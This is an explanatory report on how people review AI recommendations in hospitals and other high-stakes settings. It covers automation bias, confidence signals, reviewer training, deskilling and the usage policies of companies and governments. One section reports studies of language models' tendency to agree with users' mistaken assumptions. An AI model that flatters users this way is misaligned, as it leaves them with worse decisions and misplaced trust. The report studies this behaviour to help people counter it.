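The results may differ because checking takes more effort in some tasks than in others. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A radiologist can compare each step of the reasoning with the scan, whereas someone with a factual question may have no quick way to check whether a fluent paragraph is correct. The radiology study did not vary the effort of checking, so this is only a plausible explanation of its results.

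Citing a source can help reviewers catch wrong advice, but it can also mislead them. The 46 physicians in the study described earlier gave up right answers much more often when the wrong advice came with a citation. A citation exposes an error only if the reviewer reads the cited source and the source contains the fact that contradicts the advice. Otherwise, the citation just makes the advice look better supported.

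The doctor treating the 71-year-old man with the penicillin allergy needs to see the letter that mentions the reaction, open at the right passage. A paragraph on why amoxicillin suits pneumonia would be accurate but would not help the doctor spot the allergy. If the assistant has not searched the letters, the screen should show that the allergy field is empty and that three letters are unread. Either display points the doctor to a check that is quicker than working out the treatment from scratch.

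### Signals of doubt

Some tools show a warning only when a particular recommendation looks doubtful. Qazi and colleagues, who ran the trial with 44 AI-trained physicians, tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from June 2026. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to choose.

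The 72 physicians in the trial also had training in the use of language models. Each diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, below that, a numeric rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

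According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each produced a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the average of the three ratings determined the light's colour.

| Colour | Rule | What it asks of the physician |
|---|---|---|
| Red | The average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests | Examine the recommendation closely |
| Orange | The average is above that accuracy but below 100% | Stay alert |
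| Green | All three models are 100% confident | Standard AI safety warnings still apply |

Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests is 90%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% average 85%, so the light is red. Ratings of 95%, 95% and 92% average 94%, so the light is orange. A single rating of 99% prevents a green light. If the models are rarely certain, most sound advice will get an orange light, and the physician will mainly have to notice the difference between orange and red.

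Physicians who saw the two additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9 points, P = 0.016). The benefit is probably real but could be very small or quite large.

If the whole gain came from the three vignettes with errors, the gain on those was about 15 points, roughly half of the 28-point loss estimated for the team's earlier trial. The comparison is loose because the two trials used different models and physicians, and the second had no group that received only sound advice.

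The trial's error rate also makes the light look more informative than it would be on a ward. Suppose it turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. When half of the advice is wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights mark an error. At the hospital, the light would turn red for 40 of the 50 wrong recommendations and 95 of the 950 right ones, so only 30% of red lights would mark an error. Doctors may start to ignore the red lights if about seven in ten are false alarms.

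Such a light could still save a lot of time. At five minutes a check, doctors would need about 11 hours to check the 135 recommendations with a red light, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000. They would spend about 17 minutes for each error they could find, instead of 100. But 10 wrong recommendations would have an orange or green light, and doctors would probably check those less carefully.

The same group of physicians saw both the accuracy figure and the light, so the trial cannot show which of them worked. The figure may have done nothing, or it may have made the physicians take the light more seriously. Finding out would require two more groups, one that sees only the figure and one that sees only the light. The answer matters to a hospital because the figure costs almost nothing to display, while the light needs three more models to rate every recommendation.

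A more serious concern is that the three models may make the same mistakes. If each missed one wrong recommendation in five, independently of the others, all three would miss the same one only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), compared with 20% if they always missed the same ones. The trial may understate this problem because the researchers wrote the errors into the advice. GPT-5.1, one of the three raters, may be more likely to miss errors it made itself.

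More models would not help the man with the penicillin allergy if they all used the same record. A light that turned red whenever the allergy field was empty would be cruder, but it would catch his case.

People also respond to a confidence signal that is unrelated to accuracy. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when it displayed high certainty and 47% when it displayed low certainty, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was right equally often at both levels. A hospital should therefore test a confidence light on its own past cases before any doctor sees it, and count how many wrong recommendations are marked orange or green.

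### General warnings on the screen

The easiest measure to add is a line of text reminding users that AI can make mistakes. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review 18 studies relevant to chatbots and assistants that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff. They conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed.

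A warning might change whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether they act on it. In one trial, medical students who saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who did not. In another study, a message that AI is an unreliable source lowered people's general trust in AI, but specific false statements from an AI influenced them as much as before. Most of the studies measured only whether people acted on the answer, so there is less evidence about whether the other warnings failed to make people doubt the answer, check it, or act on their doubts.

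A permanent warning appears on all 1,000 of the hospital's recommendations, so it cannot help a doctor tell the 50 wrong ones from the 950 right ones. At most, it can make doctors more suspicious of every recommendation, which raises the false override rate along with the catch rate.

An experiment with 400 people, which Blanchard and colleagues also describe, fits this account. Participants received advice from a language model while solving logic problems and estimating quantities from images. The researchers tried adding a permanent disclaimer, highlighting the words the model was least sure of, and having the advice imply the answer without stating it. Each change reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but the changes generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly relying on the advice or wrongly ignoring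 it.

More specific warnings seem to work better, though the evidence is thin. In a study of three kinds of task, people found more errors and relied on the AI more appropriately after reading descriptions of where it tended to fail. The hospital could show the note "does not search letters from other hospitals" only when the allergy field is empty, so that the doctor has a reason to check that patient's allergies and knows where to look.

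A general warning may not protect the organisation legally either. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

### Microsoft's checklist

Companies that build AI products have begun to turn this research into advice for designers. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, published in 2025, starts by having a product team identify the mistakes the AI can make, how easily users could spot them, what harm would follow and which users are most at risk. To help with this, the team can imagine the news headline if users relied on the product too much. The framework then sets three design goals.

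| Goal | Measures it suggests | How they have done in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Give users realistic expectations | Disclaimers, introductions for new users, notes on how the system works | General warnings do little; descriptions of specific weaknesses are more promising |
| Signal when to check | Marking uncertain words, pauses, confirmation boxes, critiques by an AI | The traffic light, together with an accuracy figure, raised scores; forced thinking worked in one experiment and failed in another |
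| Make checking easier | Sources and explanations | Sources can reduce overreliance if they expose the error; explanations often raise acceptance of right and wrong advice alike |

The second and third goals are better supported, so a team with limited time should start there. Teams could easily do the opposite, because a disclaimer takes minutes to add and a screen that opens the right letter may take months to build. Confirmation boxes are also suspect, because a doctor who has already decided to approve a drug can click "yes, I have checked" without checking.

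The framework covers products that use a reliable data source. Hospital records can have gaps, so a hospital would have to add a question about what its records leave out.

Microsoft warns that many of these measures can backfire, and that even showing sources can make users trust an answer more. It recommends testing the measures with users and suggests recording accuracy, time and satisfaction. But satisfaction is a poor guide, since in the trial by Everett and colleagues at least 96% of physicians in each group enjoyed working with the tool, including the group in which some answers got worse after the advice. Overall accuracy can also mislead, as it barely changed in the experiment with meals. A hospital that follows the checklist should therefore also use seeded errors to compare the catch rate and the false override rate on the old and new screens.

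## Training reviewers to check suggestions

A good review screen can show a doctor the right letter, but the doctor still has to recognise that it rules out amoxicillin. Hospitals try to improve this part of the review through training, which can mean four different things.

| Kind of training | What people learn | How it should raise the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| General AI literacy | How language models work and why they make mistakes | People doubt fluent answers and check more of them |
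| One tool's known faults | Where this tool goes wrong, for example that it does not search letters | People know which recommendations to check, and how |
| Practice on seeded errors | Finding planted mistakes, with feedback | People find out that the tool can mislead them and check more thoroughly |
| Expertise in the subject | Medicine, law or whatever the advice is about | People notice when the advice conflicts with what they know |

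Few trials from 2025 and 2026 have randomly assigned people to training or no training and then counted how much wrong advice they accepted. The closest one tested 36 school students. The best experiments on practice with errors are more than 15 years old and used a simulated spacecraft. Studies of professionals mostly compare people who have had more training with people who have had less, and these groups may also differ in other ways.

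### General AI literacy

Courses in AI literacy can change how much people think they know about AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people role-played a language model going through training, while 133 others received different material about AI. The first group then reported higher AI literacy, averaging 55.2 compared with 51.4. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, perhaps because both sets of material discussed AI's limitations. But the experiment was about how easily an AI can persuade people, so it does not show whether the training helped them catch mistakes.

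Questionnaire scores may be a poor guide to behaviour. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) had 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15 solve six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a question to type in for each problem, but half of the suggestions left out information the chatbot needed. Pupils who had attended a two-hour workshop two days earlier accepted 51.5% of these poor suggestions, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. After accepting one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and did modestly better on the problems. Pupils' ratings of their own attitudes to AI and their own thinking habits did not reliably predict any of these results, so a hospital should not judge a course by a questionnaire at the end.

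The study cannot show which part of the workshop helped, because pupils both heard how language models fail and practised judging answers and improving their questions. The researchers also had to assign whole classes according to the timetable, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

Training that consisted only of reading a text, without any practice, had a worse result. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The first only introduced ChatGPT, while the second also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with advice from GPT-4o, which was wrong on four of them.

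| Text | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 55.9% | 19.1% |
| Introduction, limitations and tips | 48.7% | 36.8% |

The fall in how often students accepted wrong advice could be due to chance. With so few students, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. The rise in how often they rejected right advice is less likely to be due to chance.

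### Blanket suspicion

Students who read the longer text became more suspicious of ChatGPT but not much better at telling when it was wrong. If doctors at the hospital changed by the same amounts, each month they would reject about 4 more of the 50 wrong recommendations but also about 168 more of the 950 right ones.

Suspicion also did little to help students who could not solve the puzzle themselves. Across both groups, students rejected wrong advice 69 times, and in 47 of those cases they then chose another wrong answer. Doctors are in the same position if they distrust the assistant's choice of antibiotic but don't know which drug to give instead.

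Other short texts have done better. Puppart and Aru describe an earlier experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance, and another in which a short warning that an AI did worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. The warning may have worked because it told people when to be suspicious. They also cite a survey in which clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning were seven times as likely as those who knew it extremely well to choose a treatment that matched an AI's recommendation. The clinicians who learned about machine learning may already have been less inclined to follow such recommendations. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) adds that AI literacy training has worked only for people with certain characteristics.

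Training can also cover automation bias itself. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* describes a flight simulation in which people who were taught about the bias and urged to verify the system did better than people who weren't. The training reduced omission errors among students, but professional pilots in a parallel study still showed the bias despite explicit training to verify the automation.

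### Instruction in one tool's known faults

A list of a tool's faults should make doctors less suspicious of all its recommendations, because it shows them which ones to check. The most encouraging evidence is the study mentioned earlier, in which written descriptions of an AI's weak points helped people find its errors.

However, knowing about a fault may not be enough to prevent it. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested training about one fault, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots first ranked items by their usefulness for survival in an emergency, then discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and gave a final one. They did this twice before the training and twice after it.

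All 60 participants watched a video that introduced AI and its tendency to agree with users. A second video gave 28 of them general advice on writing clear questions. The other 32 learned more about this tendency and five ways to counter it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the question and asking the model for criticism and evidence.

After the specific training, the model was much less likely to give a user's mistaken item the same rank the user had given it. But it included the mistaken items about as often as before, and users' final rankings were no more accurate than the other group's. Both groups had learned that models tend to agree with users, so the experiment cannot show how either course compares with no training.

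The result suggests teaching reviewers a procedure as well as warning them that the assistant tends to agree with the user. A doctor who has only been warned might ask the assistant to be critical while the mistaken diagnosis is still in the conversation. Opening a new session with only the facts of the case removes the mistake from the model's input.

Training people to use a tool well can coincide with worse decisions. In a 2023 experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business problems to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts for it. Business Data Solutions' *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) summarises the results. On product development tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI finished 12.2% more of the work, 25.1% faster and with 40%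 higher quality. The researchers designed another task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. It was a business case in which consultants had to compare a spreadsheet with interviews.

| Help | Right answer on the case designed to defeat GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| None | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and the overview | 60.0% |

The overview may have made consultants more confident in a tool that then misled them. But if the researchers divided the consultants evenly, each of these groups had about 126 people, and chance alone could produce a 10.6-point gap between the last two. GPT-4 is also out of date, and current models might solve the case. The experiment is still a reason not to count a prompt-writing course as reviewer training, since the consultants learned how to get more out of the model, not how to tell when it was wrong.

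### Practice on seeded errors

People who have only been told that a tool can fail may not act on the warning until they experience a failure. Researchers in Berlin tested this in a simulated spacecraft, where an automated aid monitored the life support system. When something broke, the aid sounded an alarm, identified the fault and recommended a repair. The operator could open readings such as tank levels and gas flows to check whether the aid was right.

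In an experiment published in 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to use an aid that detects and diagnoses faults. They told everyone that the aid might fail, but only some trainees saw it give wrong diagnoses during the training. Those trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, and people who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who checked least. But trainees still relied on the aid to alert them to faults, and the training did not make them look at the readings more often when it reported none.

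*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports a companion experiment that reversed the training. The aid's diagnoses were now always right, but for half of the trainees it missed two of ten faults. The trainees had to record every fault they saw, and the experimenter told them after each practice round how well they had done. In the later test, the aid missed two faults and then gave one wrong diagnosis.

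| What happened in the test | Trainees who were only warned | Trainees who had met missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The practice greatly reduced omission errors at the first missed fault but did not reduce commission errors. The percentages are rough because the analysis included only 23 people, but together the two experiments suggest that people learn to distrust only the function that has failed them. At the hospital, a doctor who has practised only on wrong antibiotics may check every recommended drug but still rely on the assistant to flag failing kidneys.

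The first column also shows that people learn quickly from a real failure. Trainees who had only heard a warning did almost as well as the others once they had overlooked one fault. On a ward, though, overlooking that fault could harm a patient.

A larger experiment gives better evidence that seeing a wrong diagnosis prevents commission errors. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students use a similar aid. All had learned to diagnose faults by hand and passed a test of that skill. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. It then gave 5 or 20 right diagnoses before a final wrong one. Of the students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis, 4.5% followed the final one, compared with 20.4% of the others.

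That is 2 students against 9, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The experiment also doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. The longest sessions took two hours, and a doctor in the example hospital gets through 20 recommendations in a single day. Trust in the aid fell sharply after the first wrong diagnosis and had partly recovered by the end.

Five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it, but four of the five apparently had not taken in what they saw. Doctors who are taught only to open the patient's letters could make the same mistake. An instructor can also ask them what the letters show and whether that fits the recommendation.

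A review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that simple practice does not cure complacency. The Berlin experiments fit that conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate, since some people still followed wrong diagnoses even after encountering one. But the experiments also show that practice can help considerably when it includes automation failures.

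### Expertise in the subject

Years of medical training may protect a doctor against wrong AI advice better than any short course about AI. The breast imaging simulation described earlier, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, included ten residents in their first three years and ten more advanced residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared trainees with fully trained clinicians as they assessed children's records for autism. The software they used marked relevant behaviour in the text and suggested a diagnosis, which was sometimes wrong.

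| Study | Reviewers | Right decisions with right advice | Right decisions with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast imaging | Early-stage residents | 77% | 45% |
| Breast imaging | Advanced residents | 91% | 89% |
| Leroy and colleagues | Trainees | 69% | 0% |
| Leroy and colleagues | Fully trained clinicians | 56% | 67% |

Wrong estimates did the most harm when a cancer received a low estimate. Early-stage residents chose the right next step in 92% of cancer cases when the estimate was right, but in only 48% when it was wrong. They rated their confidence in the wrong estimates 3 out of 5, while advanced residents rated theirs 1.

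The wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, so a resident who knew the subject could easily tell they were wrong. Real errors may be less obvious, and even very experienced radiologists did badly when given wrong suggestions in the mammography study described earlier.

The autism study, with 21 clinicians, is too small to support firm conclusions. Its percentages imply that fully trained clinicians saw wrong advice in six decisions and trainees in four, so one more right answer would have moved the trainees from 0% to 25%. Trained clinicians also did slightly worse with right advice than with wrong advice, which is probably chance but might mean that they paid little attention to the software. Clinicians were about equally confident whether the software was right or wrong, so nobody could have used their confidence to spot mistakes.

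Wrong advice can affect qualified staff too. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed X-rays to 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, with help from an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. The AI's feedback improved accuracy in both groups except when it was wrong. Students' accuracy also did not improve when the X-ray showed an injury or disease. Trust in the AI fell in both groups.

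Expertise can also lead people to reject good advice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 judged 80% of the cases correctly. The table shows average results across the four displays that included AI advice. The share of correct advice that people rejected is calculated from the other figures.

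| | Tutors | People recruited online |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions without AI | 70% | 71% |
| Right decisions with AI | 72% | 75% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 30% | 20% |
| Right advice rejected | About 18% | About 11% |

Tutors caught more of the AI's errors than the other group did, but they also added more of their own. In every 100 cases, tutors corrected about 6 of the AI's 20 errors and added about 14. The other group corrected 4 and added about 9. Both groups would have made fewer errors by accepting every AI verdict.

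The first row of the table suggests a simpler explanation for this than the paradox of expertise that Chen and colleagues describe. Without AI, the tutors were no better than the others at this task, perhaps because everyone had just completed a short lesson on effective praise. Their experience may have made them more willing to overrule the AI without giving them better grounds for doing so. A hospital should therefore check how well its doctors perform on the kind of decision they will review, rather than assume that seniority is enough.

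Reviewers also cannot use expertise to fill in a missing fact, such as the 71-year-old man's allergy. Knowing the tool's faults helps them check advice that looks right, since medical knowledge is most helpful when the advice is obviously wrong.

### A training programme in five steps

These experiments suggest a programme that the hospital could run for doctors who already have the medical knowledge.

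1. Learn the fault list. Each doctor gets a page of the assistant's known faults, with a check for each one. An entry might read: "An empty allergy field can mean that nobody asked. Open the letters or ask the patient."
2. Practise on realistic cases, using the same screen and records as on the ward. The cases should cover every fault on the list, including some in which the assistant fails to mention a problem. Doctors should name the fact that decided each case.
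3. Get feedback on every miss and every false alarm. After a miss, the instructor opens the record that would have revealed the error. After a false alarm, the instructor shows why the recommendation was sound and what harm the change could have done.
4. Take a test on new cases, with no feedback until the end.
5. Repeat the practice and the test at intervals, and whenever the developer changes the assistant.

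The third step is the main protection against blanket suspicion. If an instructor praises doctors for each error they find and never mentions the good advice they refused, doctors can succeed most easily by refusing more advice. Practice cases also have to contain errors far more often than real cases do, because at the real rate a doctor would work through 20 cases to see one error. The instructor should tell doctors about this difference, and could finish with a set of cases in which only one in 20 recommendations is wrong.

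None of the experiments tested the whole sequence, and they show little about how often to repeat it. The French pupils took their test two days after the workshop, and the Berlin students saw the last wrong diagnosis within hours of the first. The hospital could retest some doctors after one month, others after three and others after six, and choose how often to repeat the training based on when the catch rate starts to fall.

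### How many errors a test needs

A short test passes too many weak reviewers. Suppose a doctor catches 40% of the assistant's errors and takes a test with three deliberately planted errors, where passing requires catching at least two. The chance of catching exactly two is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.288, and the chance of catching all three is 0.4³ = 0.064, so this doctor passes about 35% of the time.

| Test | Doctor who catches 40% | Doctor who catches 60% | Doctor who catches 80% |
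|---|---|---|---|
| 3 errors, pass mark 2 | 35% | 65% | 90% |
| 10 errors, pass mark 7 | 5% | 38% | 88% |
| 20 errors, pass mark 14 | Under 1% | 25% | 91% |

Raising the number of errors in the test from three to ten keeps out most of the weak reviewers and hardly affects the strong ones. Going from ten to 20 mainly helps with the doctors in between. Retakes undo some of the benefit. A doctor who catches 40% of errors and may take the test three times has a 73% chance of passing at least once with three errors, and a 16% chance with ten.

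The calculation treats all errors as equally hard to find and equally serious. If one of the ten could kill a patient, the hospital may want to fail any reviewer who misses it, however many of the others they catch.

The test also needs correct recommendations, to show how often doctors wrongly reject them. Suppose the hospital adds 30 and allows at most two wrong rejections. A doctor who rejects 20% of correct advice would have only a 4% chance of passing this part, while one who rejects 2% would have a 98% chance. But a doctor who rejects 5% would still pass 81% of the time. At the hospital's error rate, that doctor would have to catch 95% of the assistant's mistakes to prevent as many errors as they introduced. A 40-case test therefore cannot show that an individual doctor's review does more good than harm, although it can identify a doctor who distrusts everything.

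Results for the whole group are more precise, and the hospital can use them to find out whether its training works. A hospital with 40 doctors could train 20 chosen at random, then test all 40 before training the rest. Each group would face 200 seeded errors, enough to detect a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 60%. At five minutes a case, the test would take about 133 hours of doctors' time.

If training raised the share of wrong recommendations that doctors catch from 40% to 60%, they would stop 10 more a month. But if it also raised the share of right recommendations they refuse from 2% to 3%, they would refuse between 9 and 10 more of those a month, which would cancel nearly all of the gain. With 600 right recommendations per group, the test could easily miss a change that small. The hospital would need several times as many right recommendations to rule it out, though doctors could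 review most of them in ordinary practice sessions.

Doctors taking a test know that some of the advice is wrong, so they may catch more errors than they would on a busy evening on the ward.

### Losing the skill that review depends on

Doctors need to be able to judge a case themselves to catch a bad recommendation, and regular use of AI may weaken that ability. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors at four Polish centres began using AI in the procedure. The doctors were looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer.

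HMP Global Learning Network reports that the share of unaided colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). At the central estimate, doctors working without AI would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients out of every 1,000. According to The Hospitalist, every doctor in the study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the drop.

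The study was observational and used existing records. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other things may have changed between the two periods, such as how busy the doctors were or which patients they examined without AI. The researchers were surprised that the drop was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. Part of that could be chance, since a centre with an unusually good first period will often have a more ordinary second one.

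Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have got used to a system that points out suspicious spots, and looked less carefully when it was off. In a published reply, Levartovsky and Kopylov, two gastroenterologists in Israel, cite earlier research on automation bias. The difference matters for training because a reminder might restore attention, but only practice would restore a lost skill. Showing the same doctors recorded colonoscopies and telling them to search carefully could help distinguish the two explanations. If they still missed adenomas they would once have found, the problem would be lost skill.

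Residents who work with an assistant from their first day could be at greater risk, since they may never develop the skill. The advanced residents in the breast imaging simulation, who resisted the wrong estimates, had already completed a specialist rotation. A rotation in which the AI's answer is always on the screen might not protect residents as well.

The obvious remedy is to have doctors decide some cases without help, although the Polish study did not test this. If the hospital switched the assistant off for one case in ten, doctors would handle 100 cases a month alone. If they chose a wrong drug in 10% of those cases, compared with 5% when they reviewed the assistant's advice, they would make about five extra errors a month. The hospital could avoid those errors by using past cases with known outcomes instead. Deciding ten such cases would take each doctor about 50 minutes a month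 and would show whether their unaided skill was slipping.

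## What a usage guideline for a high-stakes tool should contain

Trained doctors still need to know which recommendations to check, how much time they have, and what to do when something looks wrong, so a hospital sets this out in a usage guideline. Model developers set some minimum rules for their customers, and governments add others, but most are too general to follow on a busy ward.

### Company policies

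The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that took effect on 12 November 2026 applies to anyone who uses the company's Claude models, including through another firm's product. It sets special requirements for recommendations in 11 high-risk areas.

| Area | Examples of recommendations it covers |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advice on a person's rights or case; documents to sign or file |
| Medical | Diagnoses, treatments, drugs and doses |
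| Finance | Personal investment and tax advice |
| Credit | Loan approvals, amounts and rates |
| Insurance | Prices, claims and coverage |
| Housing | Rental applications and evictions |
| Employment | Hiring, promotion, pay, shifts and dismissal |
| Education and credentials | Admissions, decisive exams and professional licences |
| Healthcare access | Waiting lists and eligibility for treatment |
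| Public benefits and services | Eligibility, amounts and suspensions |
| Legal status and adjudication | Outcomes of civil cases; immigration and asylum |

In these areas, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" a recommendation before anyone relies on it or carries it out. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, a licence where the law requires one, and the authority to change the recommendation, and remains responsible for the result. Whoever uses the tool must clearly tell the person affected that AI was involved, but does not have to name the model.

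Anthropic does not define "meaningfully". The policy sets no minimum time, no catch rate and no list of facts to check, so a hospital has to decide these for itself.

The requirements don't cover general information or internal summaries that don't make a final recommendation. But an assistant that only summarises the record could wrongly write "no known allergies" and lead a doctor to prescribe amoxicillin without recommending it. A hospital's guideline should cover summaries too.

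Stricter rules apply if the model controls equipment, such as a drug pump, without human approval. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it, and the dose limit must not depend on the model's output. A fixed limit might have stopped the San Francisco robot from packing 39 pills.

The requirements have changed several times. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* introduced them for uses that affect healthcare decisions and legal guidance. An earlier wording, archived by ConductAtlas, required review by a qualified professional but did not mention the authority to change the result. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) then limited the requirements to outputs that reach consumers and exempted dealings between businesses. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts seven broad categories in the 2025 version, compared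 with 11 areas and six kinds of physical action now.

Anthropic's current usage policy names drug and dose recommendations explicitly and is not limited to consumer-facing advice. The 2025 announcement had that limit, so a hospital could have argued that advice shown only to its own doctors was not covered. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) nevertheless describes most of the latest changes as clarifications, and according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, the company regards the duties themselves as unchanged.

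OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, prohibit automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". They list 12 areas, including medicine, housing, credit and migration. OpenAI does not define review and has no rule about telling the person affected. A separate rule requires "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" in tools that give other people tailored advice for which a professional would need a licence. A 2025 version of the policies banned providing such advice without a professional, while the current rule is aimed at whoever builds or offers the tool.

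The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bars automated decisions that seriously harm a person's rights in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing, unless a human supervises. This could allow a manager to supervise by watching the system's monthly totals without reviewing any cases.

### Government rules and guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes, explains when software that advises clinicians does not count as a device. One legal condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. The FDA makes four recommendations for meeting it:

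1. State the tool's purpose, its intended users and its intended patients.
2. List the information the tool needs, how to obtain it and how good it must be.
3. Explain in plain language how the developer built and tested the tool, including how well it works for different groups of patients.
4. Show the relevant facts about each patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

A tool for urgent decisions cannot meet the condition, because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. Urgent tools are still allowed, but they are regulated as devices. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has still not explained which decisions are time-critical. In one of the agency's examples, software that predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours remains a device, so the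 cutoff for time-critical decisions may be much longer than an hour.

Another example, which resembles the hospital's assistant, is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate. Several antibiotics often suit the same patient, so an assistant that always proposes a single drug might not qualify. A list of options would fit the guidance better, although radiologists in the experiment described earlier accepted more wrong advice when it came as a list.

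The guidance is not binding and mainly concerns developers, but a hospital can still use its four recommendations as a list of what to demand from a supplier.

The EU's AI Act places duties on both developers, which it calls providers, and deployers. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists tools that sort job applications as high-risk, along with some that control access to essential services, such as credit-scoring tools. Four of the Act's articles are most relevant to advice that a person reviews.

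| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers take steps to give their staff sufficient AI literacy (2024 wording) |
| 13 | Providers supply instructions on purpose, accuracy, known risks, performance for particular groups and input data |
| 14 | Providers design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it |
| 26 | Deployers assign competent reviewers with authority and support, check the input data they control, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months |

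The Commission proposed in 2025 to replace the duty in Article 4 with a task for governments to encourage AI literacy. A deployer should therefore read the amended article before relying on the 2024 wording.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that members approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Most duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, explains that they would otherwise have begun in August 2026, and that high-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. A benefits office would have to comply in December 2027, while a hospital whose assistant counts as a medical device would probably have until August 2028. Raposo considers the amendments mostly cosmetic, so deployers should not expect much lighter duties.

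The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (16 June 2026) is closer to what a reviewer needs. State agencies must document what a person has to review, who may review it and who gives final approval. For low-risk internal uses, reviewers scan the output and verify the facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates, amounts and policy references. Before releasing the output, they should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me". Higher-risk uses need a more detailed account of the risks and safeguards, but the document gives no example.

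### Which source asks for which clause

A complete guideline needs ten clauses, and none of these sources clearly asks for all of them.

| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI | FDA | EU AI Act | State of Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and excluded uses | Bans some uses | Bans some uses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who may review | Yes | Licensed advice only | Names intended users | Yes | Yes |
| Required inputs | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
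| Accuracy and weak groups | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
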